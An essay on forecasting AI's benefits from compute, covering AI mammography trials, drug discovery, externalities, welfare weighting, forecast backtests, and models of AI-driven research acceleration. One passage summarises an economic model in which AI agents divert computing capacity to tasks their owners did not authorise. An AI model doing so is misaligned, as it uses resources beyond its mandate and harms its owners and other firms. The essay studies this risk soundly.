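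Screening found 80.5 per cent of cancers in the AI group and 73.8 per cent in the other group, and false alarms were no more common with AI. The remaining cancers are "interval cancers", which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. These were 12 per cent less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, but the difference was not statistically significant. Gommers and colleagues had designed the trial to check that AI didn't make interval cancers more than 20 per cent more common. The confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more, which is below that limit.

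The rise from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent does not mean that health improved by the same amount. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that each group had about 53,000 women, so the approximate number of cancers can be calculated.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Total | 420 | 355 |
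| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening, and finding them early could save lives. Others might never have caused illness, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. Chance may also explain some of the difference. If AI had found the extra 76 without preventing any interval cancers, the share of cancers found at screening would still have risen to 78.4 per cent.

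The women being screened need to know whether they will live longer and in better health, but *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies up to 2025, found that no trial had yet reported the effect on deaths. The time saved is a more certain benefit. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* cites the Swedish trial, in which radiologists' workload fell by 44 per cent. A reduction like this matters a good deal where radiologists are scarce.

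The trial provides very little evidence about the returns to larger general models. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software was Transpara, a specialised neural network for reading mammograms. Health services could have had this benefit without the enormous training runs behind chatbots. Better software of the same kind does not necessarily bring more benefit either. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in the Swedish trial with a newer one on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had already found, up from 87.1 per cent. For interval cancers, where there was most to gain, the share was 44.5 per cent with the newer version and 45.0 per cent with the older one.

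### A drug that still needs trials

In drug development, AI can speed up the early work a lot without patients benefiting much sooner. Insilico Medicine used AI to find a drug target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and to design a drug for that target, now called rentosertib. Getting from the target to a candidate ready for further testing took roughly 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*.

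Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received the drug in a phase III trial, usually the last stage before approval. Drug Target Review reports that the trial will enrol 320 patients and treat them for 52 weeks. More compute can't shorten that treatment period. The lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of phase III if everything goes well.

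*Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives an average of 10.8 years for the three phases of cancer drug trials. If discovery takes another 18 months, the whole timetable is 12.3 years. Making discovery ten times as fast would cut that by 11 per cent, to just under 11 years.

AI could help more by choosing drugs that are more likely to work. The same review reports that nearly 90 per cent of AI-discovered drugs have passed phase I, compared with 40 to 65 per cent of drugs historically. About 40 per cent pass phase II, which tests whether a drug works, and this matches the historical rate. At those rates, about 36 of every 100 AI-discovered drugs would pass both phases, compared with 16 to 26 historically. But the comparison may overstate AI's advantage, because most of these projects rely on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely.

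Trials delay new drugs, but if 60 per cent of drugs fail in phase II, skipping it would mean giving patients many drugs that don't work. Because of the delay, an advance in 2026 may not improve anyone's health until the 2030s. A forecaster who compared each year's compute with the same year's health would miss the connection.

### Costs that fall on other people

A company deciding how much compute to buy considers its own revenue and costs, which economists call the private return. The social return also includes gains that customers keep and harm to people outside the deal. A small model shows how the two can diverge. Suppose that C units of compute create value of 20√C, the company keeps half of that value, and each unit costs 1. Each unit also does harm h to other people. Then

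company's profit = 10√C − C

net benefit to society = 20√C − (1 + h)C

Profit is highest at C = 25, whatever the harm.

| Harm per unit (h) | Compute the company buys | Best amount for society | Net benefit at the company's choice | Highest possible net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 100 | 75 | 100 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 25 | 6.25 | 0 | 25 |

The company spends and earns the same in every row, but the benefit to society ranges from 75 to 0. With no harm, the company buys too little compute because it ignores the half of the value that goes to others, but when the harm is large, it buys too much. In general, if the company keeps a share s of the value, and each unit of compute costs c and causes harm h, the company buys too much whenever s is greater than c / (c + h).

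There is some historical reason to expect too little investment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators captured only about 3 per cent of the social return to major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century. If s were 0.03, the harm would have to be more than 32 times the cost of compute for the company to buy too much compute. However, the estimate is for past technologies, and AI companies may earn part of their revenue by taking customers from each other, which is a private gain but not a social one.

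The harm also needn't be a fixed amount per unit. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an economy in which firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which divert some of it to tasks their owners didn't authorise. This can hurt other firms, as in Pinter's example of the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. In the model, a loss that hits everyone becomes more likely as agents across the economy divert more capacity. Each investor ignores this effect because one firm's agents barely change the probability. The small effects add up across firms, so investors can end up with more AI than is good for them.

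Pinter also finds that the result can reverse. In an example with two industries, more AI in one makes the other's product scarcer and more expensive. Honest work then becomes more rewarding for the second industry's agents, so total diversion falls and society would gain from more investment. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central answers implied little diversion for now. This exercise was exploratory and doesn't show how often agents misbehave, so Pinter's model is more useful for showing what to measure than for setting a tax on compute.

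Rare disasters are the hardest harms to subtract from the benefits of AI. A 1 per cent annual chance of a $10 trillion loss reduces the expected benefit by $100 billion a year, but a 0.1 per cent chance reduces it by only $10 billion. A few years without a disaster would be likely in either case, so we can't use them to tell which probability is right.

### What a pound is worth, and to whom

Adding up everyone's gains and losses in pounds assumes that a pound is worth the same to everybody. Most people would say that £100 matters more to someone on £20,000 a year than to someone on £100,000. Economists often express this with a weight:

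weight = (average income / person's income)^η

At η = 0, a pound is worth the same to everyone. At η = 1, a pound is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, and at η = 2 it is worth a quarter as much.

Suppose the average income in a country is £40,000 a year, and AI causes a person with an income of £100,000 to gain £1,000 a year and a person with an income of £20,000 to lose £300 a year.

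| η | Value of the £1,000 gain | Value of the £300 loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £1,000 | £300 | +£700 |
| 0.5 | £632 | £424 | +£208 |
| 1 | £400 | £600 | −£200 |
| 2 | £160 | £1,200 | −£1,040 |

The change counts as a benefit if η is below about 0.75 and as a loss if it is above. This matters for AI because the gains may be very uneven. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, nearly all the extra income goes to owners of capital.

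The weights also affect k, the elasticity of value to compute. Suppose AI first brings £10 billion each to a group on £20,000 and a group on £100,000. After a tenfold increase in compute, the poorer group's gain falls to £8 billion and the richer group's rises to £32 billion. The unweighted total has doubled, so k is 0.30. With η at 1, however, the weighted total rises only from £24 billion to £28.8 billion, and k is 0.08. Two forecasters who agree on every fact about AI could therefore get values of k that differ by a factor of almost four because they chose different weights.

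Research can inform the choice of η, for example by studying how people respond to risks to their own income. But how much one person's gain should count against another person's loss is a moral question. Leaving out the weights still answers that question, because it sets η to zero.

Combining money with health requires a similar judgement. The Singapore study measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), in which a year in full health counts as 1 and a year in poor health as a fraction. It estimated that screening by AI alone would miss 85 cancers, compared with 144 under standard double reading, but would produce more than 4,000 false alarms and cost 1.35 million Singapore dollars more. The extra cost is about 18,700 dollars per QALY gained, which implies a gain of roughly 72 QALYs.

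On those figures, the programme has a net benefit of about 2.3 million dollars if people value a healthy year at 50,000 dollars, and a net loss of about 630,000 dollars if they value it at 10,000. A larger trial could make the estimate of 72 healthy years more precise, but people would still have to decide what a healthy year is worth.

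## How accurate have forecasts of this kind been?

A forecast of AI's benefits based on computing power can be right about what AI will be able to do and wrong about what people will gain from it, or the reverse. Predictions of capability have a longer track record because test scores are available within months, while effects on economic growth take years to appear.

### Predicting test scores

A backtest gives a forecasting method only the data available up to some past date, then compares its predictions with what happened next. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, backtested six methods on 38 language models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups and fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and so on.

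Each method starts from either a model's training compute or its release date. The one-step methods use an S-curve to predict the benchmark score directly from that input. The two-step methods first predict a general measure of capability, then use an S-curve to predict the score from that measure. One measure is a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The other, PC-1, is the single number that best summarises a model's results across benchmarks.

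The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points, for models that were the best of their time.

| Starting point | One step | Two steps, through Elo | Two steps, through PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

For leading models, the two most accurate forecasting methods didn't use compute, probably because later models are built with better techniques as well as more compute, and the compute figures cover only pretraining. Predicting Elo first, then using it to predict scores, improved forecasts based on the date, but gave the worst results when the forecasts were based on compute. Pimpale and colleagues had few leading models to test on, and some of their test periods lasted only two months, so a difference of a point or two means little. For models of all kinds, compute predicted scores better than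 the date did (10.2 points of error compared with 14.6), presumably because companies release small and large models in the same month.

David Owen's backtest, which had an average error of 6 points over a tenfold increase in compute, first appeared in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023). At growth of 4.5-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 18 months. The error grew with distance, and the method worked only once models had begun to make progress on a test. (Owen's figure is a plain average, which is usually smaller than a root mean square, so the two backtests aren't directly comparable.)

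Pimpale and colleagues also published forecasts for January 2026. They used release dates and Elo ratings, partly because companies had mostly stopped disclosing compute. For each of two tests, they made one forecast for models with simple tools and another for models with the best software anyone had built around them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the scores at the end of 2025, along with the median predictions of 421 people whom the website AI Digest had surveyed about a year earlier.

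| Test | Forecast, simple tools | Forecast, best tools | Survey median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, where experts score 1) | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The formula was about as accurate as the survey on the first two tests and much worse on the third. Pimpale and colleagues had expected AI to reach the experts' level on RE-Bench around December 2026. It did so at least a year earlier, though still within their 95 per cent interval of August 2025 to May 2033. They had warned that their method ignored the new reasoning models and might be too cautious. The actual RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven tasks.

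### The 2050 date

Cotra's 2020 biological-anchors report, which compared AI training with the human brain, gave a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI. In a 2021 AXRP podcast interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra defined this as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster. The economy would double every two and a half years instead of every 25, or grow by about 32 per cent a year. No large economy is growing nearly that fast, so it is too early to say that 2050 was wrong.

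Cotra's inputs are easier to check. She expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate of 10.7-fold based on data from 2020 to 2025. A gap in effective compute that would take 20 years to close at her rate would take about 11 at the higher one. On a log scale, about three quarters of the error came from underestimating how fast better methods would improve efficiency. She expected about 30 per cent a year, while the later estimate is 200 per cent. She had written that she spent the least time on this part of the model.

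The same growth rate allows a crude comparison with present systems. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020. Growth of 10.7-fold a year for six years would bring the best models to around 10^29 FLOP, measured as the compute that 2020 methods would have needed to match them. That is more than Cotra's estimate based on one human lifetime (10^28) but about a thousandth of her estimate for a brain-sized model with a short horizon (10^32). AI in 2026 is very useful but has not transformed the economy, so the lifetime estimate, to which she gave only 5 per cent of the weight, was probably too low. It is too early to test her other estimates.

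Cotra has since moved her dates earlier. In 2022 her median became about 2040, partly because she had come to think that automating AI research would be enough to trigger the rest of the transformation. In *AI Timelines*, a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, she expected AI to be able to do 99 per cent of fully remote jobs in 13 years. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years and Erdil's was 40, although each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the question. In January 2026 Cotra wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that there was a 10 per cent chance of nearly full automation of AI research by the end of the year. Cotra's forecasts are of different events, so only part of the change is a revision of her original date.

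### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored recent predictions by several groups, along with his own. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Someone who read the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have predicted progress well.

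| Quantity | Whose forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon for 80% success | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
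| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's. The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

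Some of these misses come from extrapolating raw percentages, although benchmark scores usually follow an S-curve. The best FrontierMath score rose from 2 per cent in late 2024 to 40.7 per cent a year later. A logistic S-curve through those two scores gives about 91 per cent for September 2026, close to the actual 94, while adding another 39 points a year gives only about 70. Two scores are very little to go on, but Todd lists extrapolating raw percentages as one of his mistakes, along with giving too much weight to the slower trend from before 2024.

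The claim that "almost everyone underestimated" AI progress fits 2026 better than 2025. Respondents to the AI Digest survey were nearly right about FrontierMath in 2025 but too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. Cotra overestimated progress on almost every benchmark that year. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over its own development, also predicted faster progress than occurred. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. Todd cites a later update of 70 to 90 per cent.

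Judgments of a forecast's accuracy can change quickly, as Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show. In January she predicted that at the end of the year the longest time horizon would be 24 hours and the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would be 169. By March, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative. But in November METR's figure for the best public models was up to 27 hours, on new tasks, and the top index score was 174, so both of her January forecasts were only a little low.

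Cotra also made ten predictions about particular tasks. In August, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) estimated that AI was reaching such milestones 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had expected. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of her forecast, but AI was still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests. She notes that she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

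Hardly any of the predictions Todd scored were calculated from compute. They are useful for judging how far off informed people's forecasts can be over a year or two, but they don't test whether compute caused the progress.

### Revenue and the value link

Revenue is the only quantity in these surveys that comes close to measuring value, and forecasters greatly underestimated it. The AI Digest respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the correct figure was about $6.4 billion. Many of them assumed that revenue would triple at most, which would have given only $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure, whereas revenue grew 4.8-fold.

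Revenue is some evidence about the value link, because customers who keep paying for AI presumably find it worth the price. But revenue and benefit can move in opposite directions. Suppose a million people pay $20 a month for a chatbot. If competition cuts the price to $5 and the number of users doubles, revenue falls from $20 million to $10 million a month, although every user is better off. Revenue can also overstate the benefit if firms are paying for trials that they later abandon.

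These figures are not enough to estimate k, the elasticity of value to compute, because better methods, more inference compute and wider adoption all contributed to revenue, and their effects can't be separated using one year's total. The estimate also depends on how much training compute grew. Revenue grew 4.8-fold in 2025, which gives a k of about 1.04 if training compute kept growing at its earlier rate of about 4.5-fold a year. But the AI Futures Project estimates that no leading company had carried out a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's by the start of 2026. If training compute was flat, the same revenue growth gives no finite k.

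Some forecasters now use revenue to estimate capability. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) lists this as one of two candidate methods for estimating how much effective compute AI will need to automate coding fully. That may be reasonable, but these forecasters can't then use the same revenue figures as an independent check on how capability turns into value.

### Separating AI from the economy

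In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton predicted that computers would replace radiologists within about five years. They didn't, even though Hinton says about a hundred AI systems for reading scans have been approved. In an interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), he says he was wrong because cheaper readings led to more scans, and because he had based his idea of the job on a former student who only interpreted scans and "never talked to people".

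The first reason could explain the miss by itself only if demand for scans responds strongly to price. If reading makes up half the cost of a scan and AI halves the reading time, the cost falls by 25 per cent, but the number of scans would have to double to keep radiologists equally busy. Perhaps AI hasn't saved that much time yet, or the rest of the job matters more. Both possibilities concern the value link, so a better forecast of how well AI reads scans wouldn't have helped with either.

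Most economic forecasts combine the two links, so it is hard to tell which one a forecaster got wrong. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey designed to separate them. Economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public took part between October 2025 and February 2026 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). Each person first forecast the US economy, taking everything into account. They then gave the probability of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and forecast the economy under each scenario.

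Suppose Ann and Bob both expect growth of 2 per cent without rapid AI progress. Ann thinks rapid progress has a 10 per cent chance and would bring growth of 7 per cent, so her average forecast is 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.5 per cent. Bob thinks it has a 50 per cent chance but would bring growth of only 3 per cent, so his average is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2, which is also 2.5 per cent. An ordinary survey of expected growth would miss that they disagree about both how likely rapid progress is and how much growth it would bring.

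The scenarios describe what AI could do as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not anyone has adopted it.

| AI progress by 2030 | Example of what AI can do | Median forecast for US growth |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance software jobs that take a person a day | Almost no extra growth over five years |
| Moderate | Almost all such jobs that take five days | 0.1 to 0.2 points a year more over five years |
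| Rapid | Outperform all freelance programmers and paralegals, and help in any home or factory | 3.5% a year by 2050 (economists) |
| All scenarios together | | 2.5% a year |

The first two growth figures come from Klement, and the others from Karger and colleagues. The median growth forecast in every group is 2.5 per cent, higher than the usual official and private medium-term forecasts of about 2 per cent. The average economist gave a 61 per cent probability to moderate or rapid AI progress. If progress is rapid, economists expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62 to 55 per cent by 2050. Experts attributed roughly half of that fall to AI.

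Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy and less about how soon it will arrive. If they disagreed mainly about timing, their growth forecasts would come close together once everyone assumed the same scenario for AI progress. The forecasts remained far apart, particularly in the rapid-progress scenario. This conclusion fits Sarma and colleagues' point that someone can expect capable AI soon and still expect it to spread slowly.

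The scenarios describe AI only up to 2030, so two people who assume the same scenario may imagine very different AI over the following 20 years. Some of what looks like disagreement about economics in their forecasts for 2050 could therefore be disagreement about AI progress after 2030.

None of the growth forecasts for 2030 or 2050 can be scored yet. Superforecasters' poor record on AI benchmarks doesn't show that they are wrong about growth, which is much closer to the questions that earned them their reputation. Todd reports that he and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right.

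### No test of the whole chain

Nobody seems to have published a backtest of *GATE* or any other model that forecasts economic output from compute. One could run such a model on 2015 data and compare its forecast with the next ten years, but AI's effect on the economy was so small in that period that very different models would fit. The early years of *GATE*'s own forecast will be a weak test for the same reason. At the default settings, AI can do only about 10 per cent of tasks until effective compute reaches about 10^30.5 FLOP, so if AI adds little to growth before then, that will be consistent with the model even if its later automation curve is wrong.

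The grading of *AI 2027* comes closest to testing the whole chain of forecasts, because the scenario includes figures for compute, capability and revenue. Compute grew mostly as predicted, with the possible exception of the largest training run. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5 per cent, below the predicted 85 per cent, and AI was speeding up research less than in the scenario. Checking only compute and revenue would have made the scenario look almost exactly right. The overall grade also depends on the method of averaging. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned compute, and counting every prediction equally raises the average pace of progress from about 65 to 75 per cent of the predicted pace.

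For the same reason, a correct date is only weak evidence that a model is right. Suppose two forecasters in 2020 both predict transformative AI in 2032. One thinks it needs a trillion times the effective compute available in 2020 and expects tenfold growth a year. The other thinks it needs a million times as much and expects 3.2-fold growth a year. If it arrives in 2032, both dates will be correct even though at least one forecaster was wrong about the compute needed and how fast it would grow. Their predictions for effective compute would already differ by a factor of about 300 by 2025, so measuring its growth would be a much better test than waiting for the date.

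There have also been many forecasts, so some were bound to look good. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* credits Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg with predictions that have held up well, all based on the brain's operations per second. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Legg predicted that human-level AI would arrive in the late 2020s. But Moravec used the same approach to predict 2010 and later changed his date to 2040. Yudkowsky expected AI well before 2050 because either existing methods would succeed quickly or somebody would discover new ones. Astral Codex Ten considers this reasoning basically correct, though the new methods he had in mind haven't appeared.

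Accuracy over a single year doesn't show whether longer-term forecasts are right either. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as people who expected this later. The most accurate methods in Pimpale and colleagues' backtest used only dates, so they would give the same forecast for next year's models even if companies stopped buying chips.

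## What would a rigorous derivation require?

A forecaster needs a derivation to predict what would happen if companies bought fewer chips. Each step from compute to benefit has to describe cause and effect, because the prediction is about a situation that hasn't happened.

### Six conditions

The derivation has to begin by defining the outcome. "The benefit of AI in 2031" could mean US GDP in that year, the total gain over the previous five years, or extra years of healthy life, and the same slowdown could change one of these a lot and another barely at all. Capability has to be defined just as exactly. Costa treats a test score as depending on the model, the benchmark and its version, the prompt, the inference budget, the judge and the date. If a forecaster leaves any of these unspecified, the score can rise while the model stays the same.

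A rigorous derivation also needs data on compute, capability and outcomes from the same AI systems. Suppose one study relates compute to test scores for twenty small downloadable models, and another relates test scores to office work for five large closed ones. Multiplying the two results assumes that the small models' relationship also holds for the large ones. Costa found only seven systems with public figures for both compute and time horizon, and requiring outcome data as well could reduce that number.

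The data must also contain differences in compute that don't come with better methods, because otherwise the identification problem remains. Ideally, a laboratory would train several models on the same data with the same methods, changing only the amount of compute, and researchers would assign workers to the models at random. As an example of what such control makes possible, Costa mentions Pythia, a family of research models trained on data in a fixed order, with many intermediate versions saved.

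Even a good experiment covers only the models tested in it, so a forecast also requires the relationship to hold beyond the fitted range. In Epoch AI's capability index, the best score began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024, so someone who had extended the earlier line for two years would have predicted only a little over half of the actual gain. Adding participants to an experiment doesn't show whether its results will hold for later models. The forecaster needs either an explanation of why the curve has its shape, or a record of predictions published before each new generation of models and checked afterwards.

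Estimating economy-wide gains from gains on individual tasks requires a valid rule for adding them up. Hulten's theorem is such a rule for small changes, but large changes also require knowing how spending shifts as some tasks get cheaper and what people do with the time they save.

Finally, a rigorous derivation must carry the uncertainty through every link. If each of five links has a 95 per cent range from half to double its central estimate, and the errors are independent, the range for the whole chain runs from about a fifth to nearly five times the central estimate. The range is wider still if a mistake affects several links in the same direction. A forecaster who multiplies the five central estimates but reports only the last link's uncertainty will give a range that is far too narrow.

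### Adding up the routes

Cunningham and colleagues have built the most useful framework so far for combining the links. They draw AI progress as a network in which each arrow runs from an input to something it helps produce and is labelled with an elasticity. They multiply the elasticities along a route to get its effect, and add the products if there are several routes.

For example, compute can raise output because it trains better models, and also because researchers use it for experiments that lead to better methods. Take these made-up elasticities:

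- capability to training compute, 0.5
- methods to experimental compute, 0.6
- capability to methods, 0.5
- output to capability, 0.4.

The training route gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and the experimental route gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12. Increasing both kinds of compute by one per cent therefore raises output by 0.32 per cent. Measuring only the training route would miss more than a third of the effect.

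Routes can also form loops, such as AI helping with AI research or earning revenue that pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues ask when such loops would produce a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as staff or training compute.

In the simplest version, the answer depends on how each year's improvement changes with the efficiency already reached. Suppose efficiency is 100 and researchers add 50 in a year, or 50 per cent. Later, efficiency reaches 200.

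| Elasticity of yearly improvement to efficiency | Yearly improvement at 200 | Growth rate at 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 87 | 44% |
| 1 | 100 | 50% |
| 1.2 | 115 | 57% |

Growth speeds up only if the elasticity is above 1. Two routes contribute to it. Past improvements directly make new ones easier or, more often, harder to find. They also make AI more capable, and more capable AI does more research. The condition is therefore

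direct effect + (improvement to capability × capability to efficiency) > 1

### The 15 per cent threshold

To compare this condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it as a product of three quantities:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Both are assumed to triple every year, so the return is 1. The last quantity is taken to be 6.5 points on the Epoch index for each e-fold of efficiency. The middle quantity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by at least 15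 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9 per cent per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clearly positive effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain, which over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). However, the engineers were describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. On these numbers, the loop has a little over half the strength it would need.

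The threshold depends heavily on the other inputs. The table uses the range of estimates for progress in methods and adds the 3.5 points per e-fold implied by Meta's Llama models.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Threshold at 6.5 points per e-fold | Threshold at 3.5 points per e-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15% | 29% |
| 10-fold | 7% | 14% |

With tenfold progress and 6.5 points, 9 per cent would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. In the other three cases it would not.

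The 9 per cent is also an average since early 2025, while the condition concerns the next point on the index. Anthropic's staff later reported a 12-fold gain to METR, about twice the figure for an earlier model. If the two models are five points apart or less, that increase alone meets the threshold of 15 per cent per point. But these figures are self-reported, and METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, concluded that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

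Researchers can also estimate the effect of capability on research from spending. If a company divides its budget as well as possible, the elasticity of research effort to each input equals that input's share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues combine this with a figure for how far better AI can replace more AI, which they put at 0.15 to 0.3. Multiplying that figure by the share of research spending that goes on running AI gives the effect of one point on the index. For the effect to reach 0.15, the share would have to be at least half. They found no data on this share, although OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

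METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled doesn't settle the matter either, because the company's compute was growing throughout, and the condition concerns what would happen if compute stopped growing. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) goes further by carrying the uncertainty in its inputs through to the result. In its model, AI must take over research tasks quickly enough and also do more research with each unit of compute. Each requirement has a score that must exceed 1. The central estimates are 3.45 for taking over tasks (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of inputs from their uncertainty ranges, and both scores exceeded 1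 in 49 per cent of them.

Tadepalli says that 49 per cent is not the probability of such an acceleration, because the input ranges only reflect the spread of published estimates. The simulation is more useful for deciding what to measure. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the result, while learning all five other inputs together would remove 24 per cent. This partly answers Pindyck's complaint that simulating an arbitrary model thousands of times achieves nothing, although the most useful measurement could be different under another model.

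### Which links have data

Cunningham and colleagues list the evidence for each link but don't grade the links. The ratings in the table are interpretations of their comments.

| Link or input | Evidence they found | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute to capability | About 6.5 index points per e-fold | Measured, though uncertain after 2024 |
| Better methods to capability | Assumed equal to the effect of compute | Weak if methods help more at large scale |
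| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | From 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year | Weak |
| Growth in research inputs | Staff 2- to 3-fold a year, chips 3.3-fold | Weak, because spending shares are unknown |
| How far researchers can replace experimental compute | One study, with inconclusive results | Weak |
| Capability to research effort | Staff surveys and a few benchmarks | Weak, with "almost no evidence" in usable form |
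| Spending on AI that does research | None | Missing |
| Data to capability | Hardly any figures on data spending | Missing |
| Capability to GDP | "Little direct evidence" | Missing |

The first step from compute to benefits is the best measured and the last is the worst, so a forecaster could halve the error in the estimated effect of compute on capability and still know very little about how much benefit the compute brings.

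For the link from capability to GDP, Cunningham and colleagues cite Yotzov's survey of executives, most of whom reported that AI had had no effect on their firms so far. They also suggest replacing GDP with an AI company's budget. This makes the link easier to observe and is the right choice for studying how AI pays for its own development. But a budget measures what investors and customers will pay rather than what society gains, and at present most of the money comes from investors.

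### The data companies could publish

The paper asks AI companies for:

- the training compute of models released since 2024, including the compute used after pretraining
- staff numbers by role and seniority
- spending on experiments and on running AI for research, by area and over time
- total research spending, with a price index that allows for chips getting cheaper while wages don't
- gains in efficiency at several scales of training
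- spending on data
- revenue over time, and how better models affect the cost of raising money
- records of AI use on particular tasks, linked to the output of firms or industries.

Anthropic has answered a small part of this. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that, by the company's own index, Claude has led 26 per cent of its AI research and development since August and contributed to more than 90 per cent. In one week in July, 6 per cent of its research compute went to safety work. These figures show how widely the company uses AI, but not how much more research gets done when the AI improves. They also don't show how compute is split among final training runs, experiments and AI agents, which the framework needs.

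Companies have reasons to withhold data. Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic redacted some of METR's findings partly because they were commercially sensitive. The acceleration condition requires only growth rates and shares of spending, which partly solves this problem. A company could publish that research inputs grew threefold and that a fifth of the spending went on AI agents without revealing its budget. However, a competitor could infer which approach is working even from a share, so outside evaluators with access to the private data may have to do some of the estimation.

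### Experiments for the rest

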